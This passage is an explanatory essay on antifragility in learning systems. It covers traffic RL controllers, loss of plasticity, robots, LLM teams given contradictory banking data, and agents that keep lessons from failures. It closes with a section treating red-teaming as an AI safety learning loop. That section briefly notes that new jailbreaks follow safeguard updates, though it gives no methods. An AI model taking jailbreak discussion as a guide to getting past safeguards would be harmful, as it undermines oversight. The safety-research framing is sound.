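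One rival was the existing learner. Another was predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the traffic to plan its settings. When the centre lost capacity, the researchers also tested a version of predictive control that estimates the loss as it happens. The table compares the total time that all vehicles spent on the roads in the last and worst episode. It also gives the skewness, the researchers' measure of fragility:

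| Controller | Extra traffic: time saved (%) | Extra traffic: skewness | Lost capacity: time saved (%) | Lost capacity: skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing learner | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Predictive control | 13.0 | 0.86 | | 1.04 |
| Predictive control with capacity estimate | | | 31.6 | 0.92 |
| New learner | 27.6 | 0.43 | 41.9 | 0.54 |

The savings are relative to the existing learner. The paper gives the new learner's skewness under lost capacity as 0.54 in its results and 0.46 in its conclusion.

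The new learner did better largely because it held cars back for longer. The existing learner's settings closely followed the usual rush hour, so it began to let more cars in soon after the normal peak, even when the centre was still overfull. The spare-room reward contributed little. When Sun and colleagues switched it off and kept the other changes, total time under the worst loss of capacity rose by only about 3%. Most of the gain probably came from better information about the traffic.

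When the learners received only data that a city could realistically collect, the advantage shrank to 8.4% at the peak of the extra traffic and 25.8% at the worst loss of capacity. The new learner also did best in a simulation of central Zurich based on real traffic data, where the largest disruption added 24.5% to average traffic.

### Traffic still got worse as disruption grew

None of the controllers performed better under disruption. The new learner's performance only fell more slowly. For example, if disruption raised the existing learner's total time from 100 to 300, a saving of 27.6% would bring the 300 down to 217, which is still more than twice the time in ordinary traffic. Sun and colleagues claim only that their controller is "relatively more antifragile" than the others, and say that fully antifragile traffic control may be unattainable.

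Skewness needs care too. To calculate it, one takes the total time T in each disrupted episode, subtracts the average μ, divides by the standard deviation σ, and averages the cubes:

skewness = average of ((T − μ)/σ)³

The skewness is zero if total time rises in a straight line as disruption grows. It is positive if total time rises faster and faster, which the researchers count as fragile, and a negative value counts as antifragile. Every value in the results table is positive, so by the paper's measure all the controllers left traffic fragile.

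Three invented controllers show what the measure leaves out. The numbers are total times, so lower is better:

| Disruption | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 25 | +0.89 |
| Controller B | 10 | 18 | 22 | 24 | 25 | −0.89 |
| Controller C | 25 | 17 | 13 | 11 | 10 | +0.89 |

B counts as antifragile, although it is slower than A at three of the five levels and never faster. Only C does better as disruption grows, yet it gets the same "fragile" score as A because skewness doesn't depend on the order of the episodes. Like the detection rule H, skewness doesn't measure whether stress helps or harms. A low value is good only if total time is also low, as it was for the new learner.

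Gridlock can also lower the skewness. Once traffic has stopped, further disruption adds time at a steady rate, so the curve straightens. Sun and colleagues saw this when they varied the lost capacity at random around its rising trend. The existing learner's skewness peaked at 0.96 but ended at 0.75, close to the new learner's 0.73, even though the new learner cut the time by 28.1% in the final episode.

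Those runs are also a fairly direct test of whether variability helps, because the random factors averaged 1. The variation made the new learner slightly worse, both with extra traffic and with lost capacity. Only the existing learner seemed to do better with variation, under the worst loss of capacity. It had already failed and its roads were gridlocked, so a larger loss did little more harm, while a smaller one helped. The invented Classifier P behaved similarly near its floor.

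The experiment does not show whether the new learner benefited from exposure. Disruption grew in every episode, so a controller could have learned a lot and still performed worse each time. When the researchers cut the learning rates to a quarter, total time at the peak of the extra traffic more than doubled, which suggests that learning mattered. But a slower learner would also have learned less in the 50 ordinary episodes. The experiment had no control in which a copy of the new learner was frozen after episode 50 and tested on the same disruptions.

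### Two thousand tasks in a row

Learning for longer can also make a system worse at learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed this with image classifiers. They gave one network a long series of tasks built from ImageNet. In each task, the network had to tell apart a different pair of picture types, such as stop signs and school buses. It went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times, then took a test on 200 new ones.

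The pairs were random, so later tasks were no harder on average than early ones. The researchers tested the network only on the task it had just learned, so forgetting old tasks could not lower its score. Any fall in accuracy therefore meant the network had become worse at learning, which they call loss of plasticity.

The networks got up to 88% of the test pictures right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixel values. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%, or 24 more mistakes on a test of 200 pictures. With well-tuned settings, accuracy usually rose for a while before it fell.

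Another of their experiments comes close to properly testing whether a network benefits from exposure. The researchers first trained a network to recognise five classes from CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They then added five classes at a time and kept training the network on all the classes introduced so far. After each addition, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes.

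At first, earlier training helped the experienced network do better than the fresh one. After 40 classes it did worse, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. By then it had gone through its training pictures 4,000 times, compared with 200 times for the fresh network.

The effect can be even more severe in reinforcement learning, where the learner's own behaviour changes the data it receives. A simulated ant-like robot learning to walk with a standard algorithm improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Sun and colleagues followed their traffic controllers for only 75 episodes, probably too few to rule out a similar decline.

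Dohare and colleagues link the loss to three changes inside the networks. Some units "die", meaning they output zero for every example. Training can't easily revive them, because the gradient for their incoming parameters is also zero. Other units become so similar that they add little to one another. The parameters also grow larger, which tends to slow learning. In a test on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks.

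Dropout worsened the loss of plasticity, more so at higher rates. So noise that can help a network trained once on scarce data may harm one that has to keep learning.

On the shuffled digits, small networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest, with 10,000 units per layer, lost some. That network is still tiny by current standards, so the result is only weak evidence about large language models.

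### Resetting the units that do least

A new network learns well partly because its parameters are small, random and varied. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps bringing back a little of that variety. After each ordinary training step, the program does the following:

1. It updates a usefulness score u for every unit: u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the w are the parameters that carry this output to the next layer.
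2. It passes over units that are too new to judge.
3. Every so often, it picks the remaining unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming parameters.
4. It sets that unit's outgoing parameters to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does.

For example, a unit that outputs 2 and has outgoing parameters of 0.5 and −0.1 adds 2 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.2 to its score at that step (before the factor of 0.01), while a dead unit adds nothing. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the program replaced only about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512.

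This removed the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and gave the best results of any method on the long series of ImageNet tasks. Combined with a small penalty on large parameters, it also let the walking robot keep improving for all 50 million steps. The resets are deliberate damage, a little like Chaos Monkey shutting down servers, except that the program picks the units that matter least. Networks with a small amount of resetting did better than networks with none. The benefit was mostly protection against a decline, so the remedy makes the learner robust to a long series of tasks.

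The results of Dohare and colleagues are less clear-cut than their conclusion that deep networks need a random component to keep learning. On the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large parameters, which involves no randomness, let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. On the shuffled digits, the penalty only partly remedied the loss of plasticity, and adding small random changes to the parameters as well worked much better. Too little of this noise had no effect, though, and too much made the loss of plasticity much worse.

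### What later experiments added

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the basic finding but make both the problem and the remedy look more dependent on circumstances.

Some of the damage seems repairable. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), ordinary training duplicated units and reduced variety, and switching to continual backpropagation then separated the duplicates and restored variety.

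But a network that can still learn new tasks may forget old ones. *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (2025) reports that continual backpropagation kept accuracy on new tasks near that of networks trained on each task alone. The network retained roughly the last ten tasks and largely forgot older ones. The paper's own method learned new tasks about equally well without resetting any units. For a traffic controller, forgetting could be the more serious problem, because a controller that has adapted to a month of road works still needs to handle normal traffic afterward.

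Resets also don't help everywhere. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tested them on simulated robots and found that they generally did no better than the learner without resets. The paper's explanation is that the difficulty there was retaining what the learner already knew.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks kept their plasticity far longer when one task blended into the next, and suggests that the usual tests exaggerate the problem. The criticism is fair for a test that jumps from stop signs to an unrelated pair of classes. But gradual change probably doesn't remove the problem altogether, since Dohare and colleagues also saw a loss of plasticity in a slowly changing task, although that network had only five hidden units.

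*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that exposure to more varied tasks helped learners transfer skills to other tasks but hindered them when they had to keep learning. The same exposure can therefore look useful or harmful depending on whether one measures current skill or the ability to learn more.

### A robot that finds hidden abilities

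*Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* formally defines fragility, robustness, resilience and antifragility for robots that plan a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A hazard is an event that forces the robot from one state into another. A plan is fragile if a hazard can leave the robot with no way to reach its goal, robust if it avoids every state where a hazard can strike, and resilient if the robot can always make a new plan after a hazard strikes. A system is antifragile if it eventually becomes robust or resilient to the hazards it was fragile to.

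The paper's example is a wheeled robot in a warehouse, which normally moves and turns in large steps on a coarse grid. It can also take small steps, but these need finer position data, so the design hides them from the planner to save effort. The robot slides off course on an oil spill, where large steps don't work. The software identifies the spill, gets the data it needs, and makes the small steps available. The robot gets out and can use the small steps immediately at the next spill. It might also plan a shorter route through a known spill.

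This clearly explains how exposure could help, since a twin that had never encountered a spill would first have to discover the small steps. But the robot can only discover abilities that its designers have already given it. The definition is also too broad, because read literally it includes a system that was never fragile, even if that system never improves. The paper calls the work "rather preliminary" and does not measure the gain in performance.

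In 2024, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work on shared definitions. Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola report in *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* that one group defined antifragility as "the ability of a system to self-improve its resilience over (run)time". This is stricter than Taleb's convex response because the system must change itself while running.

It is also more lenient in one respect, because a system can be antifragile before it is resilient. A hospital robot whose recovery time from a blocked corridor falls from an hour to 50 minutes would qualify, even if patients need it back in five minutes.

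Another group at the seminar worked out how to measure antifragility for a robot in an emergency department's waiting room, based on the number of patients served per hour. Their method uses how far this number falls after a disturbance, how long it takes to settle, and how long it stays below an acceptable level to calculate a resilience score. Antifragility is the change in that score from one period to the next. Both periods must be long enough to include a representative set of disturbances.

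A follow-up tool, *RESMETRIC* (2025), scores the change in resilience. The score is 0 if resilience falls after every disturbance, between 0 and 1 if it sometimes rises and sometimes falls, and at least 1 if it rises every time, with higher scores for faster improvement.

These measures come much closer than skewness to measuring a benefit from exposure, because they depend on the order of events. But they lack a control, so a robot that recovers faster in its second month may do so only because its corridors were quieter or it had more ordinary practice.

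Participants at the seminar were also concerned about safety. An antifragile system should lower its risk over time, though not necessarily at every step, and they left open how to keep a system safe after it has changed itself. Burton and colleagues also note that resilience and antifragility trade off against performance. A tightly timed railway carries more trains than a looser one but handles delays less well.

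### Three copies of the same controller

Learning lets a system benefit from exposure but doesn't guarantee that it will, so whether a particular system benefits has to be measured. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, earlier training helped the classifiers at first and later hurt them, even though the learning method didn't change.

For the traffic controller, researchers could save it after the 50 ordinary episodes and make three copies. One stays frozen. One trains for 25 more episodes of ordinary traffic, and one trains for 25 episodes with disruptions. The researchers then freeze all three and test them on the same new disruptions, which none has met before, and on ordinary traffic. They repeat the whole procedure many times, since luck plays a large part in reinforcement learning. The results might look like this, with invented total times:

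| Copy | Ordinary traffic | New disruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 100 | 180 |
| 25 more ordinary episodes | 97 | 172 |
| 25 disrupted episodes | 101 | 150 |

The disrupted copy beats the frozen one by 30 under new disruptions, but 8 of that could have come from extra practice of any kind. The remaining 22 is the benefit of exposure to disruption, which also lowers performance in ordinary traffic by 4. A city with few disruptions might reasonably prefer the copy that practised on ordinary days. The same experimental design would suit other learners that people can copy, including language-model agents that keep notes between tasks.

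The work on plasticity suggests adding a step after the test. The researchers would unfreeze the copies and give each the same number of episodes to learn something different, such as traffic with a bridge closed. If the disrupted copy learned more slowly than the others, it would have gained its present skill but lost some of its ability to adapt. The researchers would also need to continue the training well beyond 25 episodes. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, researchers who stopped after the first few additions would have seen only the benefit.

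## Teams of language models given contradictory and outdated information

Bank supervisors often have to judge a bank from figures that conflict or are out of date. In *When Stress Becomes Signal* (May 2026), de la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez of Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish bank, tested how well teams of language models handle such information. The conflicting and outdated information lowered the judged quality of every team's reports by about a third. The researchers still called every team "antifragility-compatible", meaning that its response to stress contains patterns that a future learning system could use.

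### Five arrangements and four kinds of bad information

The researchers generated 50 clean prompts, each asking for an assessment of a bank's risks from figures such as its capital, liquidity and bad loans. They then made ten stressed versions of each prompt, 500 in all, by adding four stressors:

- Conflict: contradictory claims, such as a note that capital is both comfortably above target and below the level that triggers a recovery plan.
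- Load: extra caveats, ratios and supervisory notes.
- Ambiguity: vague phrases, such as "that buffer" in place of a named figure.
- Drift: outdated or mismatched reporting periods.

Each stressor has an intensity from 0 to 1, which the researchers drew at random for every stressed prompt. The average intensity ranged from 0.32 for ambiguity to 0.58 for load.

Five arrangements of language models answered the same prompts. The baseline was a single model call. In the hierarchy, four specialists covered different risks and a fifth call combined their work. The debate had an optimist, a pessimist and an arbitrator. The adaptive team started with a debate and added a controller that could request a stricter summary. In the ensemble, three analysts worked independently and a fourth call built a consensus.

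An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 on coherence, well-grounded new inferences, handling of contradictions and preservation of structure. Quality is the average of these four scores. The last two columns of the table belong to the second half of the analysis.

| Arrangement | Quality, clean | Quality, stressed | Fall (%) | Jensen gap | Average fitting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
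| Single call | 0.831 | 0.566 | 31.8 | 0.0787 | 0.104 |
| Hierarchy | 0.814 | 0.547 | 32.8 | 0.0867 | 0.116 |
| Debate | 0.834 | 0.553 | 33.7 | 0.0780 | 0.113 |
| Adaptive team | 0.821 | 0.553 | 32.6 | 0.0809 | 0.115 |
| Ensemble | 0.840 | 0.543 | 35.4 | 0.0975 | 0.129 |

A single model call scored highest on the stressed prompts, so teamwork gave no protection. The ensemble scored best on clean prompts but worst on stressed ones.

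The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The judge takes points off answers that ignore a contradiction or an outdated figure, and a clean prompt contains neither, so part of the fall may reflect stricter marking. Some of the changes in the answers also look sensible. After the prompt became contradictory, the single call raised one invented bank's risk rating from "Moderate" to "Moderate-to-High / Watchlist", as a careful analyst might.

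### From scores to "effective stress"

The researchers' second finding depends on a quantity they call effective stress, which is roughly how stressed a prompt seems to have been, judging by the answer. They calculate it separately for each arrangement:

1. Fit a formula for each of the four scores that predicts it from the four stress intensities, including their squares and some of their products.
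2. For every answer, work backwards to find the intensities whose predicted scores best match the judge's actual scores.
3. Compare the spread of these reconstructed intensities with the spread of the intensities in the prompts.

Let x be the intensities in the prompt, s the judge's scores and Ŝ the fitted formulas. Apart from weights on the individual scores, the reconstruction looks for the x′ that minimises

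‖s − Ŝ(x′)‖² + 0.05 ‖x′ − x‖²

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the real intensities. For example, suppose coherence is the only score and conflict is the only stressor. Suppose also that the formula predicts a coherence of 0.6 when conflict is 0.4, and 0.5 when conflict is 0.6. If a prompt has a conflict of 0.4 but the answer's coherence is 0.5, the reconstruction puts the effective conflict at about 0.57, because the penalty keeps it below 0.6.

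The spread is the average of ‖x‖² minus ‖average x‖², which equals the sum of the four variances. It can't be negative, by Jensen's inequality. The "Jensen gap" in the table is the spread of effective stress minus the spread of designed stress. The designed spread was about 0.186, and the effective spread ranged from 0.264 to 0.284. The researchers call an arrangement antifragility-compatible if the gap is above 0.01, resilient if it is between −0.01 and 0.01, and fragile if it is below −0.01. All five arrangements had gaps far above 0.01, even at the lower ends of their 95% confidence intervals.

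This gap is very different from the one of the same name in Taleb's detection rule, because the researchers use performance only to estimate effective stress. A positive gap therefore doesn't mean that the answers benefit from variability. The researchers could test for that benefit with the same data, because the squared terms in their formulas describe how each score curves as stress rises.

### Fitting errors can produce a positive gap

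If the formulas predicted every score perfectly, the reconstruction would return exactly the intensities in the prompts, and the gap would be zero. The whole gap therefore comes from the part of the scores that the formulas fail to predict. On average, the formulas explained less than half of the variation in scores (an R-squared between 0.45 and 0.49). R-squared was about 0.7 for preservation of structure but only 0.24 to 0.35 for handling contradictions.

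The unexplained part may contain real patterns, but it also contains differences between the banks, chance variation in the models' answers and quirks of the judge. These random errors widen the spread, just as adding an unrelated random number to each value in a list usually increases its variance. If the formulas were straight lines, the gap could hardly be negative, because fitting a line leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the designed stress.

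The errors also seem large enough to produce a gap of 0.0787, which requires a random error of only about 0.14 in each reconstructed intensity. In the example above, a miss of 0.1 in one score moved the intensity by 0.17, and the typical miss in the real data was slightly more than 0.1.

The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. The ensemble, the hierarchy and the adaptive team have the three largest gaps and the three largest fitting errors, in the same order. Only the single call and the debate rank differently on the two measures, and their gaps are almost equal. De la Chica and colleagues attribute the ensemble's large gap to the variety of its independent analysts, which they say exposes the most to learn from. A simpler explanation is that its scores were the hardest to predict. Five arrangements are too few to decide between these explanations, but the single call's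 positive gap shows that the effect doesn't require a team.

The best evidence for real structure is that the stressors had different effects. In the debate, the spread grew most under conflict, which makes sense for a method designed to bring out disagreement. In the adaptive team, it grew most under drift, which the controller monitors. But the differences are small. Under conflict, the standard deviation rose by 0.060 in the debate, 0.057 in the hierarchy and 0.056 in the ensemble.

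The confidence intervals don't rule out random error, because they come from resampling the same answers, errors included. A better test would add random noise as large as the real errors to scores generated from the fitted formulas, then run the reconstruction on them. If the gap still came out near 0.08, the reported gaps would be no evidence of structure. De la Chica and colleagues don't report such a test, although it would need no further calls to a language model. They could also average out much of the error in individual answers by measuring the spread on the smooth curve they fit from designed to effective stress, as their definition of the gap suggests.

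The researchers also acknowledge other limits: none of the arrangements improved under stress, effective stress is an estimate, they tested only banking, the automatic judge may be biased, and nothing in the experiment learns. They hope to use the gap to decide where to add learning, for instance by sending contradictory prompts to a debate. But they expect that the gap might either shrink or stay positive as a team improved, so they would still have to measure quality to know whether the learning had worked.

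So far, the teams have shown no benefit from a higher dose of stress, which lowered the quality of their output. They also can't benefit from past exposure to stress, because they keep nothing from one prompt to the next.

### Lessons from failure, tested on new tasks

Other researchers have built agents that keep lessons from past tasks. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web search or a customer database. A program can store the lessons and add them to later prompts, so the agent and its notes together could benefit from exposure to stress even if the model itself doesn't change.

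Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, tested this on customer service for a simulated shop. A second agent studied failures on 16 tasks and revised the first agent's memory. The researchers then tested the revised memories on 86 tasks not used for the revisions. Success rose from 54.1% with the starting memory to between 63.1% and 71.5%, except with one revised memory that never became active. A repeat run with the starting memory gave the same average, give or take about 7 points, so the gains are unlikely to be chance.

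More revision didn't always help. One memory reached 71.5% after two rounds but ended at 63.4%. There was also no clear gain on airline tasks, where the agent already completed 73% of one test set and 81% of the other.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from a running list of unfinished goals rather than from stored skills. Across all 114 shop tasks, the plain agent's success rate was 58.1%. Adding the list raised it to 82.0%, and adding ten skills as well raised it to 83.6%. When the researchers kept the skills in view throughout and let the model decide when to use them, success fell to 65.6%. The second agent could also revise the list's format, so the list may reflect lessons from failure, but a good checklist might have helped even without those lessons.

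Agents can also store lessons as small sets of extra parameters, called adapters. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), an agent that fails a task writes itself some short training examples, trains an adapter on them and loads it for similar tasks later. Adapters from 28 failures on easy research questions raised success on 86 harder, unseen questions from 40.7% to 51.2%. The agent with adapters also got a second try, but an agent given a second try without adapters reached only 43%.

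The agent with adapters solved 18.9% of 185 previously failed tasks all three times it saw them again, compared with 9.7% for retrying. It still got more than four in five wrong at least once.

Results on repeated tasks are weaker evidence. In *XferAgent* (2026), agents attempted the same 165 questions three times, and cumulative accuracy rose from 56.4% to 74.6%. *XferAgent* notes that this doesn't show an improvement on unseen questions.

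### Whether failures teach more than successes

An agent with notes from its successes might have done just as well. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compared the two kinds of lesson on the same 720 tasks, in which agents had to find and use the right tools. The lessons came from individual steps that had gone well or badly:

| Lessons kept | None | From failures | From successes | From both |
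|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers (%) | 68.1 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| Right tools found (%) | 75.2 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 81.1 |
| Turns per task | 6.1 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

Agents were more accurate with any kind of lesson than with none, but the differences in accuracy between the kinds could easily be due to chance. Lessons from failures made the agents search more widely, while lessons from successes made them faster. Some of the benefit carried over to different work. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.0% with fixed lessons from another user, whose tasks were mostly of other types, and to 78.0% with lessons built up on the user's own tasks.

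An agent can perform worse when its memory includes failed attempts. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple agent that looked up similar past tasks before starting a new one. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, its average success rate in two simulated environments fell from 56% to 38% when its memory included failures as well as successes. Another agent, which pruned and reorganised its memory, fell only from 62% to 54% with the same model, and rose from 77% to 81% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

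### Practice under harder conditions

The experiments so far mostly compare agents with and without lessons. They lack the control proposed for the traffic controller, a copy given the same amount of ordinary practice.

Wei and colleagues changed the order of tasks, which partly tests whether agents gain from difficulty. The simple agent averaged 69% when it did the hard tasks first and 57% when it did the easy ones first. The agent that reorganised its memory averaged 81% and 77%, respectively. The researchers suggest that succeeding on hard tasks gives agents more useful experience. But both orders contained the same tasks, and the scores cover the whole series, so the study had no separate final test after different amounts of difficulty.

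The closest match is an experiment that changes the model's parameters instead of its notes. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 by reinforcement learning. In some practice attempts, simulated users gave vague or inconsistent instructions, or tools returned errors, incomplete results or misleading information. These stressors are much like those in the banking prompts. The noisy attempts replaced up to half of the ordinary ones and became harder as the agent adapted. The control used the same training method without noise.

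These are the success rates of the smaller model on food-delivery tasks:

| Training | Noisy tasks (%) | Ordinary tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in up to half, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Noise in up to half, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Moderate noise during training helped, but noise in every attempt wiped out most of the benefit of training. Across six kinds of task and both model sizes, agents trained with rising noise beat the control by 1.25 to 7 points on noisy tasks and 0.5 to 3 points on ordinary ones. This benefit from exposure carried over to standard benchmarks outside the training environment. However, the tests used the same broad kinds of noise as the training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the agents would handle unfamiliar kinds. The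 agents gained nothing from noise during the tests, where the larger model completed 60.3% of ordinary shop tasks and 43.2% of noisy ones.

Agents can improve on hard tasks by practising only easy ones. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training on easy tasks in a simulated web shop raised a model's performance on hard ones by 60.1 points. Training on easy tasks first and hard ones later worked better still. A control trained only under easy conditions can therefore be a strong baseline.

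But what an agent learns in calm conditions can hurt its performance when conditions change. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), an agent that had built up skills in a clean environment solved 9 of 50 noisy tasks, while the same agent without those skills solved 16. The paper attributes this to the assumptions that skills contain about the environment where the agent learned them. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem on changing websites, where one skill-learning method's success rate fell from 53.7% on the original sites to 15.8% when the changes interfered with carrying out actions.

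### How a bad lesson survives

Wrong lessons can also be hard to remove. An agent may follow a mistaken rule, store a record of what it did and later derive the same rule from that record, even if someone has deleted the original rule. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction and reports associations between old and new lessons that are consistent with it.

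The effect of keeping lessons depended on the model. With Llama-4-Scout, an agent using one established method of storing rules completed 7.2% of unseen household tasks in a simulation, compared with 29.3% for an agent without memory. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the same method reached 88.0%, compared with 70.4% without memory. Wang and colleagues' method instead keeps records of what happened, writes new advice for each task when it seems useful, and then discards the advice. It reached 54.7% with Llama and 96.0% with Qwen. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) also supports keeping the evidence from failed attempts, so that an agent can check the basis of a lesson before using it again.

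Memory can lower a model's score on easy tasks. On the easy questions in *EvoMemBench* (2026), a model without memory scored 52.1% and the best memory method scored 50.0%, although memory was more useful on harder questions. Writing a lesson also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), 115 of 142 failures resembled at least one later failure, despite the lessons added in between. The number of failures the lessons prevented is unknown because there was no matching run without lessons.

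The banking teams would be well suited to testing stored lessons under stress. One copy of the ensemble could keep notes from 100 stressed prompts and another from 100 clean ones, and both could then assess new banks from contradictory information. The judge from the original experiment would be a poor choice for scoring the results, because a note such as "mention every contradiction" could raise the score without improving the assessment. Comparing the assessments with what later happened to real banks would be better, provided that the models haven't already read about it.

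## Red-teaming and repair: AI safety as a system that learns from failures

Companies that build AI agents are learning systems too, on a much larger scale than agents that store lessons. These companies use red teams, people or programs that attack a model on purpose so that developers can repair its weaknesses before someone exploits them. Even if each version of the model is frozen, like the network in the aircraft, the developers, testers and successive models together could benefit from the attacks, much as Netflix's engineers may benefit from chaos engineering.

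In *Position*, Ming Jin of Virginia Tech and Hyunin Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that passing one test before release is weak evidence of safety, and that developers should ask whether a system's dangerous blind spots shrink over the years.

### The real world and the world developers expect

Jin and Lee compare two versions of the same environment. Each has a set of situations, the actions available in each situation, the probabilities of where each action leads, and a reward for each action, which can be negative. The true environment, M, has the real probabilities and rewards, while the perceived environment, M†, has the ones a company or research community believes in. The two differ because people tend to underestimate rare events and misjudge how bad they would be.

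A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let V(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns in the true environment, π* the best policy there, and π† the policy that looks best in the perceived environment. The robustness gap is

Δ = V(π*) − V(π†)

Suppose a company can release an agent with broad access to its customers' computers or one with narrow access. It believes the broad agent is worth 100 and the narrow one 95, so it releases the broad one. But the broad agent occasionally does serious damage, so it is actually worth only 60, while the narrow one is worth 93. The company's choice therefore yields 33 less than the alternative would have. Optimising further against its own estimates wouldn't help, because they leave out the damage.

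Jin and Lee prove a lower limit for the gap:

Δ ≥ c − (δ + ε)

Here c is the company's error about the policy it chose (40 in the example), δ is how much better that policy seemed (5), and ε is the error about the truly best policy (2). The result is again 33. The gap is therefore large when two policies look almost equally good but the company is far more wrong about the one it chooses.

Jin and Lee call a large gap a "black swan event" and argue that such events are inevitable in complex AI systems. Their theorem shows only that, in any environment with at least three situations and two steps, one can construct mistaken beliefs that lead to a catastrophically bad policy. It doesn't establish whether real companies hold such beliefs. Jin and Lee also point out that researchers disagree about extreme risks from AI, so at least one camp must be wrong. But a company unsure which camp is right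 can still choose a cautious policy.

The historical evidence is more convincing. After researchers discovered adversarial examples, they found several other kinds of attack that the field had considered unlikely or impractical. Jin and Lee also note that new jailbreaks often appear within days of an update to a language model's safeguards.

### Regret, and how it should fall

Regret measures how much worse someone did than they could have done. Suppose driving to work takes 50 minutes on Monday and the train takes 35. On Tuesday a strike slows the train to 60 minutes, while driving takes 30. A commuter who drives both days spends 80 minutes travelling. Taking the train both days would have taken 95, so driving was the best fixed choice and the commuter's "static regret" is zero. But choosing the faster option each day would have taken only 65 minutes, so the "dynamic regret" is 15. Dynamic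 regret suits a changing environment, where no single choice stays best.

Jin had already used this idea in *Preparing for Black Swans*, where a system is antifragile if its total dynamic regret is a strictly concave function of how much the environment varies. For example, regret might rise from 10 to 20 when variability rises from 100 to 400. More variability still increases the total harm, as it would for System B in the opening section, but each extra unit adds less. Because higher regret means worse performance, a concave curve for regret corresponds to Taleb's convex curve for performance.

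If the environment changes at a steady rate, variability grows steadily with time. In this example, the average regret falls from 0.1 per step after 100 steps to 0.05 after 400. In 2025, Jin and Lee defined antifragility as this falling average and divided the learning into two loops.

In the fast loop, developers improve their policy within their current picture of the world, for instance by retraining a model against a list of known attacks. In the slow loop, they revise the picture itself, for instance by adding a kind of attack that nobody had considered. If Δ(t) is the average gap during the fast loop that follows revision t, the regret after T revisions is

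R(T) = [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)] / T

The system is antifragile if R(T) falls as T grows, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if R(T) rises. Jin and Lee expect R(T) to stay level for long in few systems, because threats accumulate when developers don't keep up with them.

### Why a falling average is not enough

Two invented companies show what this definition leaves out:

| Revision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
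|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A: gap | 40 | 32 | 26 | 21 | 17 | 14 |
| Company A: average regret | 40 | 36 | 32.7 | 29.8 | 27.2 | 25 |
| Company B: gap | 40 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Company B: average regret | 40 | 25 | 20.7 | 19 | 18.4 | 18.3 |

Suppose company A meets no new kinds of attack and slowly learns to handle the old ones. Its regret falls, so it counts as antifragile, although it has had no shocks to gain from. Company B fixed a serious flaw early on and has become less safe with every revision since. It also counts as antifragile, because its early gap of 40 keeps its average regret so high that the later, smaller gaps still lower it. If its gap reached 20 at the seventh revision, its average regret would finally rise, to 18.6.

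The definition can also be too harsh. If attackers improve quickly, a company's gap may grow despite excellent red-teaming. The company would then count as fragile, even though it might have done far worse without a red team.

A control is missing here, as it was for the traffic controller. It would be a copy of the model that gets ordinary training instead of training on the red team's findings, and new testers would attack both versions. This is feasible for the fast loop but much harder for the slow loop, because nobody can copy a company's staff.

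The gap is also hard to measure, since nobody knows the best policy in the true environment. Jin and Lee allow a comparison with the best picture of the world that the community can build, but this leaves out any danger missing from both pictures, so the measured gap could be zero just before a disaster. They suggest detailed simulations and statistical estimates of the uncertainty. They also warn that many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a higher score may only mean that the model is more capable.

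### Objections from sceptics

One objection is that developers already update their models often. Jin and Lee reply that these updates are reactive, and that new weaknesses can appear faster than developers patch the old ones. They want each failure to lead to repairs that also cover related failures, so that new weaknesses appear less often. That is a useful standard, but a company could meet it through ordinary updates if the repairs were broad enough.

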